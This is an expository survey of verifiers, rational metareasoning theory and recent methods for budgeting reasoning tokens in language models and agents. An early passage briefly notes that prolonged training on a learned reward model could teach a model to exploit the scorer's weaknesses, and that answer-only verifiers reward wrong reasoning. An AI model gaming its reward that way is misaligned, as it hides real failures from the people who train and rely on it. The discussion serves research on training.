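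The verifier therefore sets the standard for what counts as correct. R1-Zero's questions and answers came from outside the model. Absolute Zero's model writes its own questions, but Python determines which answers are right, much as a fixed benchmark determines which edits help the Darwin Gödel Machine. The model cannot revise this standard, and a mistake in it would train the model to make the same mistake.

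Many tasks have no such program. For qualities such as helpfulness, DeepSeek trained another model to predict human preferences and used that model's scores as rewards when training R1. It used these scores only in the last 400 steps, because longer training on them could teach R1 to exploit the scoring model's weaknesses.

Even when answers are easy to check, the verifier usually doesn't check the steps that led to them. Abdulsalam and colleagues could check every step because their tasks had exact rules. A proof assistant can do the same for a proof in a formal language, but language models write most of their mathematics in ordinary prose, where a wrong argument with the right answer gets the same reward as a correct one.

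## Choosing what to compute by what it is worth

A reasoner with limited time has to decide which step to take next and when to stop. NARS decides using priorities and random draws, and a language model trained on rewards follows the habits those rewards strengthened. Neither calculates what a further step would be worth. The theory of rational metareasoning treats each piece of thinking as an action that takes time and can improve decisions.

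### From Good and Simon to Russell and Wefald

The economist Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that people rarely have the time or mental capacity to find the best option, so they settle for one that is good enough. He called this satisficing. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, gives the example of someone who wants a hotel room that costs less than $150, lies within five miles of a conference, has at least three stars and includes breakfast. She looks at rooms one at a time and books the first that meets all four conditions. This saves effort, but she may reject an excellent room for $100 because it is six miles away, and then book a barely adequate one for $149.

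Satisficing doesn't specify how much effort finding a better room is worth. In 1968, the statistician I. J. Good proposed that a chess program could choose which positions to examine by the expected benefit of examining them. He later contrasted ordinary "type I" rationality with "type II" rationality, which he defined as "the maximization of expected utility taking into account deliberation costs" (quoted in Russell and Subramanian, 1995, *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*).

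*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces the mathematics of choosing computations to Ronald Howard's 1966 theory of the value of information, which measures how much a fact is worth before anyone has learned it. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald built a general theory of metareasoning on this idea between 1988 and 1991. They also tested it on the board game Othello, and report in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that their program soundly beat a standard search program while examining significantly fewer positions, even though both judged positions by the same formula.

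### The value of one more step

Let s stand for what an agent knows now, and s′ for what it will know after a computation c. Let μᵢ(s) be the expected value of option i given s. If the agent will act straight after c, the value of computation is

VOC(c) = E[maxᵢ μᵢ(s′)] − maxᵢ μᵢ(s) − cost(c).

The first term is the expected value of the option that will look best after the computation, and the second is the value of the option that looks best now.

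Suppose that option A is worth 10 for certain and option B is worth 0 or 18 with equal chance. B's expected value is 9, so an agent that acts now chooses A and gets 10. If it first learns what B is worth, it chooses B half the time and gets 18, and chooses A the other half and gets 10. The average is 14, which is 4 more than the agent gets by acting now, so learning B's value first is worthwhile if doing so reduces the payoff by less than 4.

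If B were worth 0 or 8 instead, the agent would choose A whatever it learned, so the computation would be worth nothing. If the agent's probabilities are right, a computation never has a negative expected value before subtracting the resources it uses, because the agent can always ignore the result. Comparing a computation's expected benefit with the resources it uses also gives a rule for stopping. *MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models that keep reasoning for too long.

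*Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) shows that a simpler rule, such as choosing whichever computation provides the most information, can do much worse than this calculation. Suppose an agent has to guess two facts. One is the result of a fair coin toss, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 1. The other is whether a machine has a fault, which has a probability of 10 percent, and the penalty for a wrong guess is 100. Learning the coin's result provides 1 bit of information and reduces the average penalty by 0.5. Learning the machine's state provides only 0.47 bits but reduces the average penalty by 10. An agent that went by information alone would look at the coin. Tuisov shows that changing the penalties can make the information rule's choice arbitrarily poor compared with the best one.

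### Two coins

The formula above assumes the agent will act after a single computation. Suppose B is worth 18 if two hidden coins show different sides and 0 if they match. Looking at one coin doesn't help, because whatever it shows, the other still matches it half the time. B's expected value stays at 9, and the agent still chooses A. The one-step value of looking at either coin is therefore zero, before subtracting anything for the resources it uses.

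Looking at both coins raises the expected result from 10 to 14. If each look subtracts 1 from the result, an agent that looks at both can expect to end with 12. An agent that judges the value of each look on its own refuses the first one and ends with 10.

Russell and Wefald already knew that this single-step assumption was "untenable in general", although it worked well enough in Othello. The assumption also often fails in practice. A game-playing program may estimate a move's value by simulating many random games, and one more game rarely changes which move looks best. *MCTS Based on Simple Regret* (2012) reports that the one-step value of a single simulation is therefore often zero, even when many simulations together would be worth the computing time.

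Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the one-step rule continues computing, the best possible policy would too. The one-step rule may therefore stop too early, but never too late.

They also describe a less short-sighted rule, the blinkered policy, for problems in which each computation concerns only one option. It considers any number of further computations about a single option, not just one computation. Both coins concern B, so looking at both would be worthwhile under this rule.

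### Thinking as a sequence of decisions

The full solution is to treat thinking as a game of many moves. At each point the agent can stop and take the option that looks best, or pay for another computation and then face the same choice with more knowledge. The value V(s) of knowing s is then

V(s) = max( maxᵢ μᵢ(s), max over c of [E[V(s′)] − cost(c)] ).

Working backward solves the two-coin problem. An agent that has seen both coins gets 14 on average. An agent that has seen one can stop with 10, or give up 1 to see the other and get 14 on average, so its position is worth 13. An agent that has seen neither can stop with 10, or give up 1 to see a coin and reach the position worth 13. Looking is better, so its position is worth 12.

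The value of a computation also depends on what the alternatives are. Hay and colleagues give an example with three options. X is worth −1.5 or 1.5, and Y is worth 0.25 or 1.75, with equal chances. Z has a known value. The agent can learn the value of X or Y for 0.2 each. The table shows its expected result if it continues optimally after the first check:

| Value of Z | Stop at once | Check X first | Check Y first |
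|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.20 |

When Z is worth 1, the agent can fall back on it if Y turns out badly, so it should check Y first. When Z is worth 0, the agent would keep Y even if Y turned out to be worth only 0.25, unless it also checked X, so it should check X first. The agent therefore cannot score each computation without considering the other options. Many game-playing programs used such scores, which came from the theory of slot machines, where every trial wins or loses real money. A simulated game takes the same amount of computation whether the move is good or bad, so Hay and colleagues argue that these programs too rarely simulated moves that looked poor. The slot-machine theory also has no rule for when to stop.

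### How long an optimal agent can think

The expected number of computations can't exceed the gain from learning everything divided by the amount each computation subtracts from the agent's payoff. The gain from learning everything about the two coins is 4, so an agent that loses 1 per look should make at most 4 looks on average.

A single run of simulations can still go on for a very long time. Suppose an agent chooses between a bet that wins half the time and a bet that is equally likely to have a win probability of one third or two thirds. A win is worth 1, and each simulation of the uncertain bet subtracts 0.005 from the agent's payoff. The best policy is to continue until the simulated wins and losses differ by two. This takes 3.6 simulations on average, well below the limit of about 17 on that average. But a win and a loss cancel out, so two simulations that start from a tie return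 to a tie with probability 4/9. (Hay and colleagues give this probability as 1/3, which appears to be a mistake.) About 1.7 percent of runs are still undecided after ten simulations, and no fixed number of simulations guarantees that a run will finish.

Some problems have a fixed limit on how many simulations an optimal agent would run. If the uncertain bet's success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each simulation reduces the agent's payoff by c, then an optimal agent would never run more than 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 247 when c = 0.001. This limit lets a program find the best policy exactly, in time proportional to 1/c².

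### Why the exact solution costs too much

Such cases are rare. If an agent can check n true-or-false facts, it may know that each one is true, know that it is false, or not know which, so there are 3ⁿ possible states of knowledge. The two-coin problem has 9, but with 20 facts there are about 3.5 billion, and the equation has to assign a value to each one that the agent might reach. Checking all 20 facts takes only 20 steps. Tuisov concludes that solving the equation exactly is generally as hard as the original search problem, and Russell and Subramanian think it is often harder.

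Horvitz and Breese (1990) point out in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* that even a rough calculation of how best to solve a problem takes time that could have gone into solving it. Suppose a program's usual method takes 60 seconds, and 5 seconds of analysis would find one that takes 20. The analysis is worthwhile because it cuts the total to 25 seconds. Another 5 seconds of analysis that found a 17-second method would raise the total to 27 seconds.

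### The regress of deciding how to decide

A reasoner has to decide how long to deliberate. Thorstad illustrates this problem with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. She could pick an amount at once or deliberate first, so she must also decide how to deliberate. She could make that second decision at once too, or first think about how to make it. Each decision leads to another one level up, and each new level takes time.

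Some theorists have tried to show that the levels eventually agree. Barton Lipman proved in 1991 that, under certain conditions, the series of decision problems approaches a limit that includes every possible way of deliberating. A rational agent would then take the best option in the limiting problem. But reaching the limit usually takes uncountably many levels, so the result has little relevance to an agent short of time. Philippe Mongin found in 2000 that his version has a solution only if the agent's way of deliberating leads to the same action whatever the facts, which would make deliberating pointless.

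Simon replied that we should judge an action by the deliberation behind it. If satisficing is a sensible way to book a room, then booking the room it selects is rational, even if a much better room was available. Thorstad objects that this merges things we should assess separately. In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, although it costs 5. Experiments suggest that they sense the risk of a mistake, so their monitoring of their own thinking seems to work, yet their reasoning still goes wrong somewhere. Thorstad prefers to judge each level by its own standard, so on his view a sensible method can lead to an irrational choice without paradox.

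A reasoner can always ask for one more decision about how to decide, just as Lewis Carroll's Tortoise could always ask for one more premise. In both cases the regress ends with something the reasoner does without first justifying it. Every computer already does this, since the outermost part of its program simply runs, but that doesn't tell us what the outermost part should be.

### Bounded optimality

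Russell and Subramanian answer by changing what the optimization is about. Instead of looking for the best action, or the best sequence of thoughts before an action, they look for the best program. Let M be a machine and E the set of environments it may face, with their probabilities. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected result of running program l on M in those environments. The bounded-optimal program is

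l* = argmax V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over the programs that can run on M. The value of a program already includes the effects of all the time it spends thinking, at every level. If a program would do better with less metareasoning, then some other program with less metareasoning scores higher. The regress disappears because nothing in the program has to be the result of a decision the program made.

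A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would choose perfect moves but run out of time in every game. So no real computer can run the perfect player that decision theory describes. Each computer does have a best possible chess program, because the number of different programs that could fit in its memory is finite. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory has about 67 million bits, so the number of possible programs has about 20 million digits. Russell and Subramanian write that they have not yet identified the best one for chess.

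The definition does not specify how to find the program, so in a sense the regress passes to the designers, who have to decide how long to search. This is still progress, because the designers search once, before the machine is in use, while an agent that reasons about its reasoning has to do so for every decision. But a machine that develops its own methods has to do at least part of the search while it is running, and the result depends on how well its starting program learns. Russell and Subramanian leave this case open, though they expect that a learning program too small for its environment would never settle into one best form and would have to keep rewriting itself as it became obsolete.

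### Choosing a whole method by its speed and quality

Finding the best program becomes manageable if its designers restrict it to a few ready-made methods. Suppose a program has three ways to reach a decision. The fast one takes 2 seconds and earns an average reward of 0.2, the medium one takes 5 seconds and earns 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds and earns 0.7. If the deadline is known, the program should use the method with the highest average reward that finishes in time, which is the medium one if it has 6 seconds and the slow one if it has 8.

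If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds, running several methods in turn can help. When the deadline arrives, the program acts on the best answer it has:

| Program | Average reward | Chance of having no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Slow method | 0.21 | 70% |
| Medium method | 0.25 | 50% |
| Fast method, then medium | 0.25 | 20% |

Russell and Subramanian used this approach to design a simulated mail sorter, which has to read the postal code on each letter before the next letter arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks that took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, and the slower networks were more accurate. When letters arrived every 10 seconds on average, the best sequence of networks performed about 7 percent better than the best single network on the same hardware. Sequences did particularly well when the arrival times varied a lot.

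They also show how a program can handle an unknown deadline. The program runs the best method for a deadline of 1 second, then the best for 2 seconds, then for 4, 8 and so on. On a machine four times as fast, this series does at least as well as a program designed for the actual deadlines. Suppose the deadline is 7 seconds. The best method for 8 seconds is at least as good as any that takes 7. By the time the program finishes running it, it has used at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds' worth of computing, which the faster machine completes in under 4 seconds.

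### Learning which method suits which problem

The mail sorter uses the same sequence for every letter. In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described the more general task of choosing a method for each problem, which he called the algorithm selection problem. It starts with a set of problems, a set of methods, a measure of performance and some features of each problem that a program can measure quickly. The goal is to find a rule that uses a problem's features to choose the method that will perform best on it.

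This approach has worked very well for satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values for variables that make a logical formula true. Many programs can solve such formulas, but one may take seconds on a formula that takes another hours, and then be far slower than the other on the next formula. Lin Xu, Frank Hutter, Holger Hoos and Kevin Leyton-Brown built SATzilla, which chooses from a portfolio of these programs. They timed each program on a large collection of formulas and fitted models that predict its running time from features such as the ratio of constraints to variables. Given a new formula, SATzilla first runs one or two programs briefly in case the formula is easy. If they don't solve it, SATzilla measures the features and runs the program with the shortest predicted time. In the 2007 international competition for such programs, versions of SATzilla won three gold medals,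 one silver and one bronze.

SATzilla's advantage over its rivals came from choosing well among programs that other people had written, not from a better way of solving formulas. This is the most modest grade of self-developed reasoning. A portfolio can't solve a problem that none of its programs can solve, and the learned rule for choosing among them may fail on problems unlike those it was trained on.

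### Universal search

A portfolio can include every possible program. Leonid Levin described a way to do this, called universal search, in 1973. It works for any problem whose solutions a program can check, such as finding the factors of a number. Universal search runs all programs side by side and gives a program of ℓ bits a share of 2^−ℓ of the total time. (The programs must be written in a language in which no program is the beginning of another, so that the shares add up to at most 1.) The search checks every output and stops at the first correct solution. Some programs run forever, and no general test can identify them all, but they don't keep the other programs from running because each gets only its small share of the time.

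If some program of ℓ bits finds and checks a solution in t steps, universal search takes at most about 2^ℓ × t steps. The factor 2^ℓ is the same for easy and hard versions of a problem, so computer scientists call it a constant. The table shows how large it is:

| Length of program | Slowdown | Search time if the program takes 1 second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 million | 12 days |
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 35,000 years |
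| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10¹⁶ years |

Eighty bits is ten bytes, about the length of one short word and a number. Schmidhuber illustrates how large such constants might be with a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, which corresponds to a program of about 415 bytes.

Universal search can still beat ordinary methods on large enough problems. Suppose the best known method takes 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n, while a 40-bit program that nobody has discovered takes n² steps. Universal search is slower than the known method up to n = 51 and faster from n = 52. At that size it takes about a month on a computer that performs a billion steps per second. But few useful programs are as short as 40 bits, and nobody can know in advance that one exists.

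Universal search uses methods that nobody gave it, much as the logical inductor benefits from any trader that detects a pattern. But it learns nothing from these methods and starts from scratch on each new problem. It also spends no time on metareasoning, because each program's length fixes its share of the computing time in advance.

### How people choose a strategy

People often choose sensible ways of thinking, even though they can't try every method and don't seem to calculate the value of each thought. Resource-rational analysis explains this by treating human habits of thought as good uses of a limited brain. In *Humans*, Griffiths calls the approach closely related to bounded optimality.

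In 2017 Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths published a model of how people choose among mental strategies. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes it as a contextual bandit, a learning problem in which someone sees the features of a case, picks one option and finds out only how that option turned out. In the model, a person gradually learns to predict how good an answer each strategy will give and how long it will take, and favors the strategy with the best predicted result after subtracting a penalty for the time. This is Rice's selection rule, learned from experience. A quick prediction replaces deliberation about how to deliberate, so the regress doesn't arise.

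Lieder, Griffiths and their colleagues tested the model by having people sort lists by hand. The participants learned two methods. Cocktail sort moves back and forth through the list, swapping neighbors that are in the wrong order. Merge sort builds short sorted lists and combines them into longer ones. The better choice depends on the list, as the number of comparisons for 16 items shows:

| List of 16 items | Cocktail sort | Merge sort |
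|---|---|---|
| Already in order | 15 | 32 |
| In reverse order | 120 | 32 |

When participants could choose the method, they quickly learned to fit it to the list. Their choices agreed with the model but not with earlier theories, some of which assume that people learn only how well each method has worked overall.

Critics object that resource-rational models can fit almost any behavior. If someone chooses A without finding out what B is worth, we can call this rational by assuming that the effort of finding out would have outweighed the expected gain of 4. If she does find out, we can assume that the effort was smaller than the gain. Researchers who can also choose the person's goals and available strategies have even more room to make the behavior look optimal. Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis made a similar complaint in 2012 about Bayesian models of the mind, which they compared to just-so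 stories. *Pushing the Bounds of Bounded Optimality and Rationality* (2023) proposes that people can alter some of their own mental limits and that these limits are therefore part of what they optimize. This may well be true, but it gives researchers another assumption they can adjust to fit the behavior.

The objection is weaker when researchers separately measure the time or effort each method takes and predict choices they haven't seen. In the sorting experiment, Lieder and Griffiths's team knew which methods the participants had learned and could time how long each one took. Everyday thinking is harder to test this way, because nobody has a list of the strategies a person could have used.

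## Whether reasoning models spend their thinking well

The people who sorted lists by hand learned to match their method to the list. A reasoning model, a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, has a similar choice with every question. It can think for longer, write several answers and compare them, search through alternative steps, call a tool such as a Python interpreter, or stop and answer.

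Suppose a model has 8,000 tokens for a problem. One long attempt would succeed half the time, and each of four 2,000-token attempts would succeed 30 percent of the time. If a program can check the answers and the attempts fail independently, the four short attempts are better, because at least one succeeds with probability 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76 percent. Without any way to tell right answers from wrong ones, the model has to pick one of the four at random and succeeds only 30 percent of the time, so the long attempt is better.

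Longer thinking is also worth far more on some problems than on others. Wen and colleagues list results for Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, with its usual reasoning and with an instruction to skip it:

| Test | Reasoning skipped | Usual reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 88.0%, 1,403 tokens | 93.4%, 4,725 tokens |
| AIME 2024 | 30.0%, 7,726 tokens | 70.0%, 10,537 tokens |

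About 3,300 extra tokens per problem raised the score on MATH-500 by 5 points, while about 2,800 raised the score on the much harder AIME by 40 points. Researchers call it overthinking when a model keeps reasoning after further reasoning has stopped helping. Overthinking wastes tokens and sometimes leads the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

### Effort settings and routers

Companies that sell reasoning models give customers some control over how long the models think. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, Anthropic let developers set a maximum number of thinking tokens for each request. Anthropic's February 2026 announcement of Claude Opus 4.6 describes four effort levels, from low to max, and an adaptive mode in which the model decides when a request needs longer thought. According to OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, a router sends each ChatGPT request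 to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model. The router takes into account the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needs, and instructions such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trains the router partly on how often users switch models by hand.

An effort level gives the model a rough measure of how much a better answer is worth to the user, which the model can't work out alone. Users often don't know how much more thought would improve the answer, so a router has to estimate this. Both usually handle one request at a time, so neither has to divide a limited amount of thinking among several questions.

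### An exam with one budget

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested that decision in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, using exams in which all the questions shared one budget of reasoning tokens. Each exam had 5, 10 or 20 competition mathematics problems from Omni-MATH. The model saw every question and its point value at the start, and could work in any order, skip questions or return to them. They tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, plus DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro, on 50 exams of each length.

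The best allocation solves a knapsack problem, in which someone has to fill a bag of limited capacity with the most valuable set of items. Suppose a model has 6,000 tokens for these four questions:

| Question | Points | Tokens needed | Points per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 5,000 | 2.0 |
| B | 6 | 2,000 | 3.0 |
| C | 5 | 2,000 | 2.5 |
| D | 5 | 2,000 | 2.5 |

A model that starts with A earns 10 points and runs out of tokens during B. A model that skips A can solve the other three and earn 16. Taking the questions with the most points per token first is a good but imperfect rule. With 5,000 tokens and only A and B to choose from, a model following it would pick B and earn 6 points, when picking A would have earned 10.

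Fan and colleagues estimated how many tokens each question needed by giving the questions to the same model separately, with a limit of 40,960 tokens for each. They assigned a value of zero to any question the model still got wrong.

The models mostly started at the top of the exam and worked down. The table shows average rank correlations, with 0 meaning no relationship:

| Relationship | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
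|---|---|---|---|
| Order of work and position in exam | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Tokens spent and position in exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Tokens spent and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Tokens spent and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

Models spent more tokens on harder questions, but this tendency faded as the budget tightened. Fan and colleagues conclude that a model keeps going once it has started a hard question and does not set tokens aside for it in advance. The five open models did substantial work on 80 percent of the questions in the short exams and 40 percent in the long ones. DeepSeek-V4 Flash reached only 23 percent of the questions in the long exams.

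In one set of ten-question exams, reasoning models did no better than chance at picking the questions that offered the most points per token. The questions a model worked on overlapped by 59 percent with an equal number of those top questions, the same as a random selection would. They overlapped by 76 percent with the questions printed first. The models also spent 32 percent of their tokens on questions they had failed to solve when given them alone.

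This standard is somewhat unfair, because it depends on how much reasoning each question takes, which nobody knows until the model has tried it. A single failed attempt also doesn't prove that a question is beyond the model. But the point values were printed beside the questions, and they made almost no difference.

Fan and colleagues compared the shared budget with an equal split, in which the model answered each question separately with an equal share of the tokens. With 5 questions, scores were an average of 2.6 points higher under the shared budget. With 20, all seven models scored lower than under the equal split, by an average of 5.0 points. Some of that loss may come from the distraction of having 20 questions in one prompt rather than from poor allocation.

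Telling the models to plan their token use helped them reach more questions. Coverage in the long exams rose from 40 to 54 percent for the open models, but they still worked largely in the printed order, and the link between tokens and points weakened.

The clearest failure came when easy questions carried the most points but the hardest were listed first. The two DeepSeek-V4 models lost 16 to 19 points on average compared with the same exams in easy-first order, while Qwen3-32B lost nothing. On the hardest-first exams, the correlation between the order in which Qwen3-32B worked through the questions and the printed order was 0.55 when hard questions earned the most, 0.26 when all earned the same, and −0.25 when easy ones earned the most. This model did respond to points, at least when the valuable questions were also easy, so the general conclusion that models ignore points is a little too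 strong.

Fan and colleagues repeated the test with short Python functions, asking four of the models to predict what each function returns. The budget of 3,000 tokens was enough for about three questions. The models followed the printed order almost exactly, with a correlation of 0.99, and points again had almost no effect on their choices.

### Charging for each token

One repair is to train the model to think only when thinking pays. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, based a reward on the value of computation. For a question x, a right answer y and a chain of thought z, the reward is

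R = ln P(y | x, z) − ln P(y | x) − 0.1 × (number of tokens in z),

where P is the probability that the model itself gives to the answer. If a 20-token chain raises the probability of the right answer from 1 to 90 percent, it gains ln 90 ≈ 4.5, loses 2 for its length and earns 2.5. If the probability was already 60 percent, the same chain gains only 0.4 and earns −1.6.

The model wrote four chains for each question, and training kept those with above-average rewards. With this penalty per token, ten extra tokens are worth writing only if they make the right answer about 2.7 times as probable. Unlike the value of computation in Russell and Wefald's theory, the reward depends on the finished chain and the right answer. The trained model has neither when it decides how much to write.

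The tests covered school science, common sense, simple mathematics and logical deduction. The main comparison was with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on any chain that led to a right answer:

| Model | STaR | Reward with a charge for length |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 47.4%, 223 tokens | 50.1%, 171 tokens |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 61.9%, 215 tokens | 63.5%, 146 tokens |

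The differences in accuracy are within the margin of error, but the savings in tokens are clear. The models also learned to reason less on easy questions. De Sabbata and colleagues called a question easy if the original model could answer it without reasoning, and the smaller trained model's reasoning chains were about half as long on easy questions as on hard ones.

### Three problems under one limit

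A penalty for length still treats each question separately. In *ROI-Reasoning*, Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a stricter version of the shared exam. The model sees three mathematics problems at once but must answer them in the given order and can't go back. Before each problem, it announces a token range (under 256, 256 to 512, or more than 512) or says it will skip the problem.

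Training has two stages. The model first learns from its own successful attempts, labeled with the number of tokens they used, and from problems labeled "skip" because it failed every attempt at them. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model earns a point on a problem only if the answer is right and its length matches the announced level.

The reported gain of up to 417 percent comes from papers that put the harder problems first and allow 512 tokens in total. The table shows the average number of problems solved out of three, all with the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B:

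| Version | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Original model, prompted to estimate its costs | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Trained in two stages for right answers only | 0.68 | 1.19 |
| ROI-Reasoning | 0.93 | 1.12 |

The 417 percent is the increase from 0.18 to 0.93, which compares a trained model with an untrained one that only received different instructions. The third row is a fairer comparison because that version also went through two stages of training but didn't output a cost level. ROI-Reasoning does 37 percent better than that version with 512 tokens and slightly worse with 1,024, the limit used in training. Outputting a cost level therefore seems to help mainly when the token limit is tighter than in training.

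The training carried over to papers with four or five problems. With five problems and 1,024 tokens, the trained model earned 35 percent of the points on hard papers, compared with 13 percent for the original model. But the trained model made little use of a larger budget. With 4,096 tokens for three problems, it solved 1.13 on average, almost the same as with 1,024. It may have learned to write short answers whatever the limit, or the remaining problems may have been too hard for such a small model.

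### A second model that watches the first

Wen and colleagues leave the reasoning model unchanged and add a controller with 4 billion parameters. At the ends of paragraphs, the controller reads the reasoning so far and picks one of four actions. "Continue" adds nothing. "Fast think" inserts an instruction to give only the essential steps, "skip think" inserts one to take the most direct route to the answer, and "stop think" inserts one to state the conclusion.

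The controller learned from 7,500 mathematics problems, using several attempts at each. A right answer earns between 1 and 1.5, with shorter right answers earning more than longer ones. If three right attempts take 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000 tokens, they earn 1.5, 1.25 and 1. A wrong answer earns −1 whatever its length, so the controller gains nothing by cutting off reasoning that the problem needed.

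During training, the controller worked only with a 7-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Wen and colleagues then paired it with other models without further training. The averages below cover three mathematics tests and GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions:

| Reasoning model | Alone | With controller | Change in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 53.3% | 59.0% | −47% |
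| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 62.3% | 62.1% | −46% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0% | 70.5% | −50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0% | 74.1% | −54% |

The controller was trained only on mathematics, but it also shortened answers to programming problems by 33 to 72 percent without lowering accuracy. This is the best evidence among these repairs that a learned rule for how much to reason can apply to new subjects and new models.

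The savings are more reliable than the gains in accuracy. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the 7-billion-parameter model's improvement from 50.0 to 56.7 percent amounts to two problems. When Wen and colleagues tried four other reward settings, the controllers scored between 31 and 44 percent on AIME, all below the model's score without one.

The controller mostly learned to let the reasoning continue. On the hardest problems in MATH-500, it chose "continue" 0.6 percent of the time before training and 77 percent afterwards. Much larger general-purpose models did worse in the same role because they cut too much of the reasoning. With GPT-5.6-Luna as the controller, accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 85.2 to 76.4 percent.

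Running a second model takes memory and time, but the shorter answers saved more time than the second model used. With both models on one graphics processor, Qwen3-8B took 22 seconds per GPQA question instead of 81. Fixed rules for when to step in worked badly. A controller that stepped in every 300 tokens made the answers longer on all five tests.

*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system in which a second model also supervises the first, but people wrote most of the system's rules. The second model rates the problem as easy, medium or hard, and the rating determines a strategy and a maximum number of steps. It then checks the first model's reasoning for errors when words such as "wait" become too frequent, and inserts advice if it finds any. The system raised a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model's average accuracy on three mathematics tests from 84.0 to 85.7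 percent and cut the number of tokens by a third.

### Choosing the next piece of work

An agent that makes hundreds of model calls has more to decide than when to stop. It may have a nearly complete proof with one doubtful lemma, and could try to prove the lemma, have the whole argument checked, or start again. Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Thinking*, make this choice a separate task. In their Meta-Reasoning Agent, workers attempt the problem while a controller decides what they should do, in a repeated cycle of four stages:

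1. Assess: update a short summary of what the work so far has established.
2. Propose: list possible next steps, without being told the remaining budget.
3. Evaluate: choose the step that seems most worth its cost.
4. Dispatch: write the instructions and select which earlier results each worker will see.

The third stage resembles a calculation of the value of computation, but the controller makes a judgment in words rather than calculating a number. Each stage can take several model calls, which count against the same budget as the workers' calls. The designers fixed the cycle, which ends the regress of deciding how to decide.

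Dahal and colleagues compared this agent with a direct-control agent that used the same workers but chose each action in a single call, after reading the full history of the run. Both could make up to 100 model calls per problem, or 1,200 on ProgramBench, where the agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and from running the original. The other tests covered olympiad proofs, the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, and LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many dependent steps. Each entry gives the score with direct control, then with the four stages:

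| Test | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad proofs | 82.7 → 91.3 | 93.3 → 94.6 | 78.0 → 80.2 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5 → 84.2 | 75.8 → 79.2 | 77.5 → 80.0 |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5 → 62.7 | 64.7 → 65.1 | 65.3 → 66.5 |
| ProgramBench | 46.9 → 48.7 | 63.7 → 71.5 | 65.3 → 67.2 |

The four stages did better in all twelve comparisons, though several of the gains are small. The proof test has only 30 problems, and GPT-5.5 improved on it by about 3 marks out of 210.

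The two agents had the same allowance but used different amounts of it. On ProgramBench, direct control with GPT-5.5 stopped after using about 18 percent of its calls, while the Meta-Reasoning Agent used nearly all of its own, roughly five times as many. Part of the Meta-Reasoning Agent's advantage may come from working longer. Dahal and colleagues point out that direct control with Opus 4.8 doubled its calls as its allowance grew and gained only 2.6 points, so extra work alone doesn't guarantee a large gain. But they did not compare the agents at equal spending. They also changed the summary, the stages and the use of memory at once, so the results can't show which of these changes matters.

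Careful control doesn't help on short runs. With 400 calls on ProgramBench, Opus 4.8 scored 56.6 percent with the four stages and 62.7 percent with direct control. The Meta-Reasoning Agent also did worse on the chess problems in LongCoT-mini. In the runs that Dahal and colleagues examined, it seems to have overthought over the course of a whole run, as further checking led it to abandon correct answers.

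The method needs no training, and it used the same four stages on all four tests, with some changes to the prompts. How much it helps depends on the model. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained most on the three reasoning tests but least on ProgramBench, where GPT-5.5 gained most.

### Whether a model can tell how hard a question will be

A model that could predict its token use and its chances of success could solve the exam problem almost directly. Zhao and colleagues report that the levels of token use ROI-Reasoning announced matched the actual levels 87 to 92 percent of the time. The model could achieve this without accurate self-knowledge by fitting the length of its answer to the announcement, since it controls how much it writes and training rewarded it for making the two agree. The levels are also coarse, and the problems came from the same kinds of sources as those used in training. In one failure,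 the model underestimated a problem and ran out of tokens before it could answer the last one.

Dong and colleagues assume that rating a problem's difficulty is much easier than solving it. Wen and colleagues doubt that the question alone contains enough information to rate it, because a problem can be easy for one model and hard for another, and may become easy once the model finds the right approach. Their controller's behavior fits this view. It intervened more often on GPQA than on AIME with every model they examined, and switching from Qwen3-8B to the larger Qwen3-14B made it intervene more often on some tests and less often on others.

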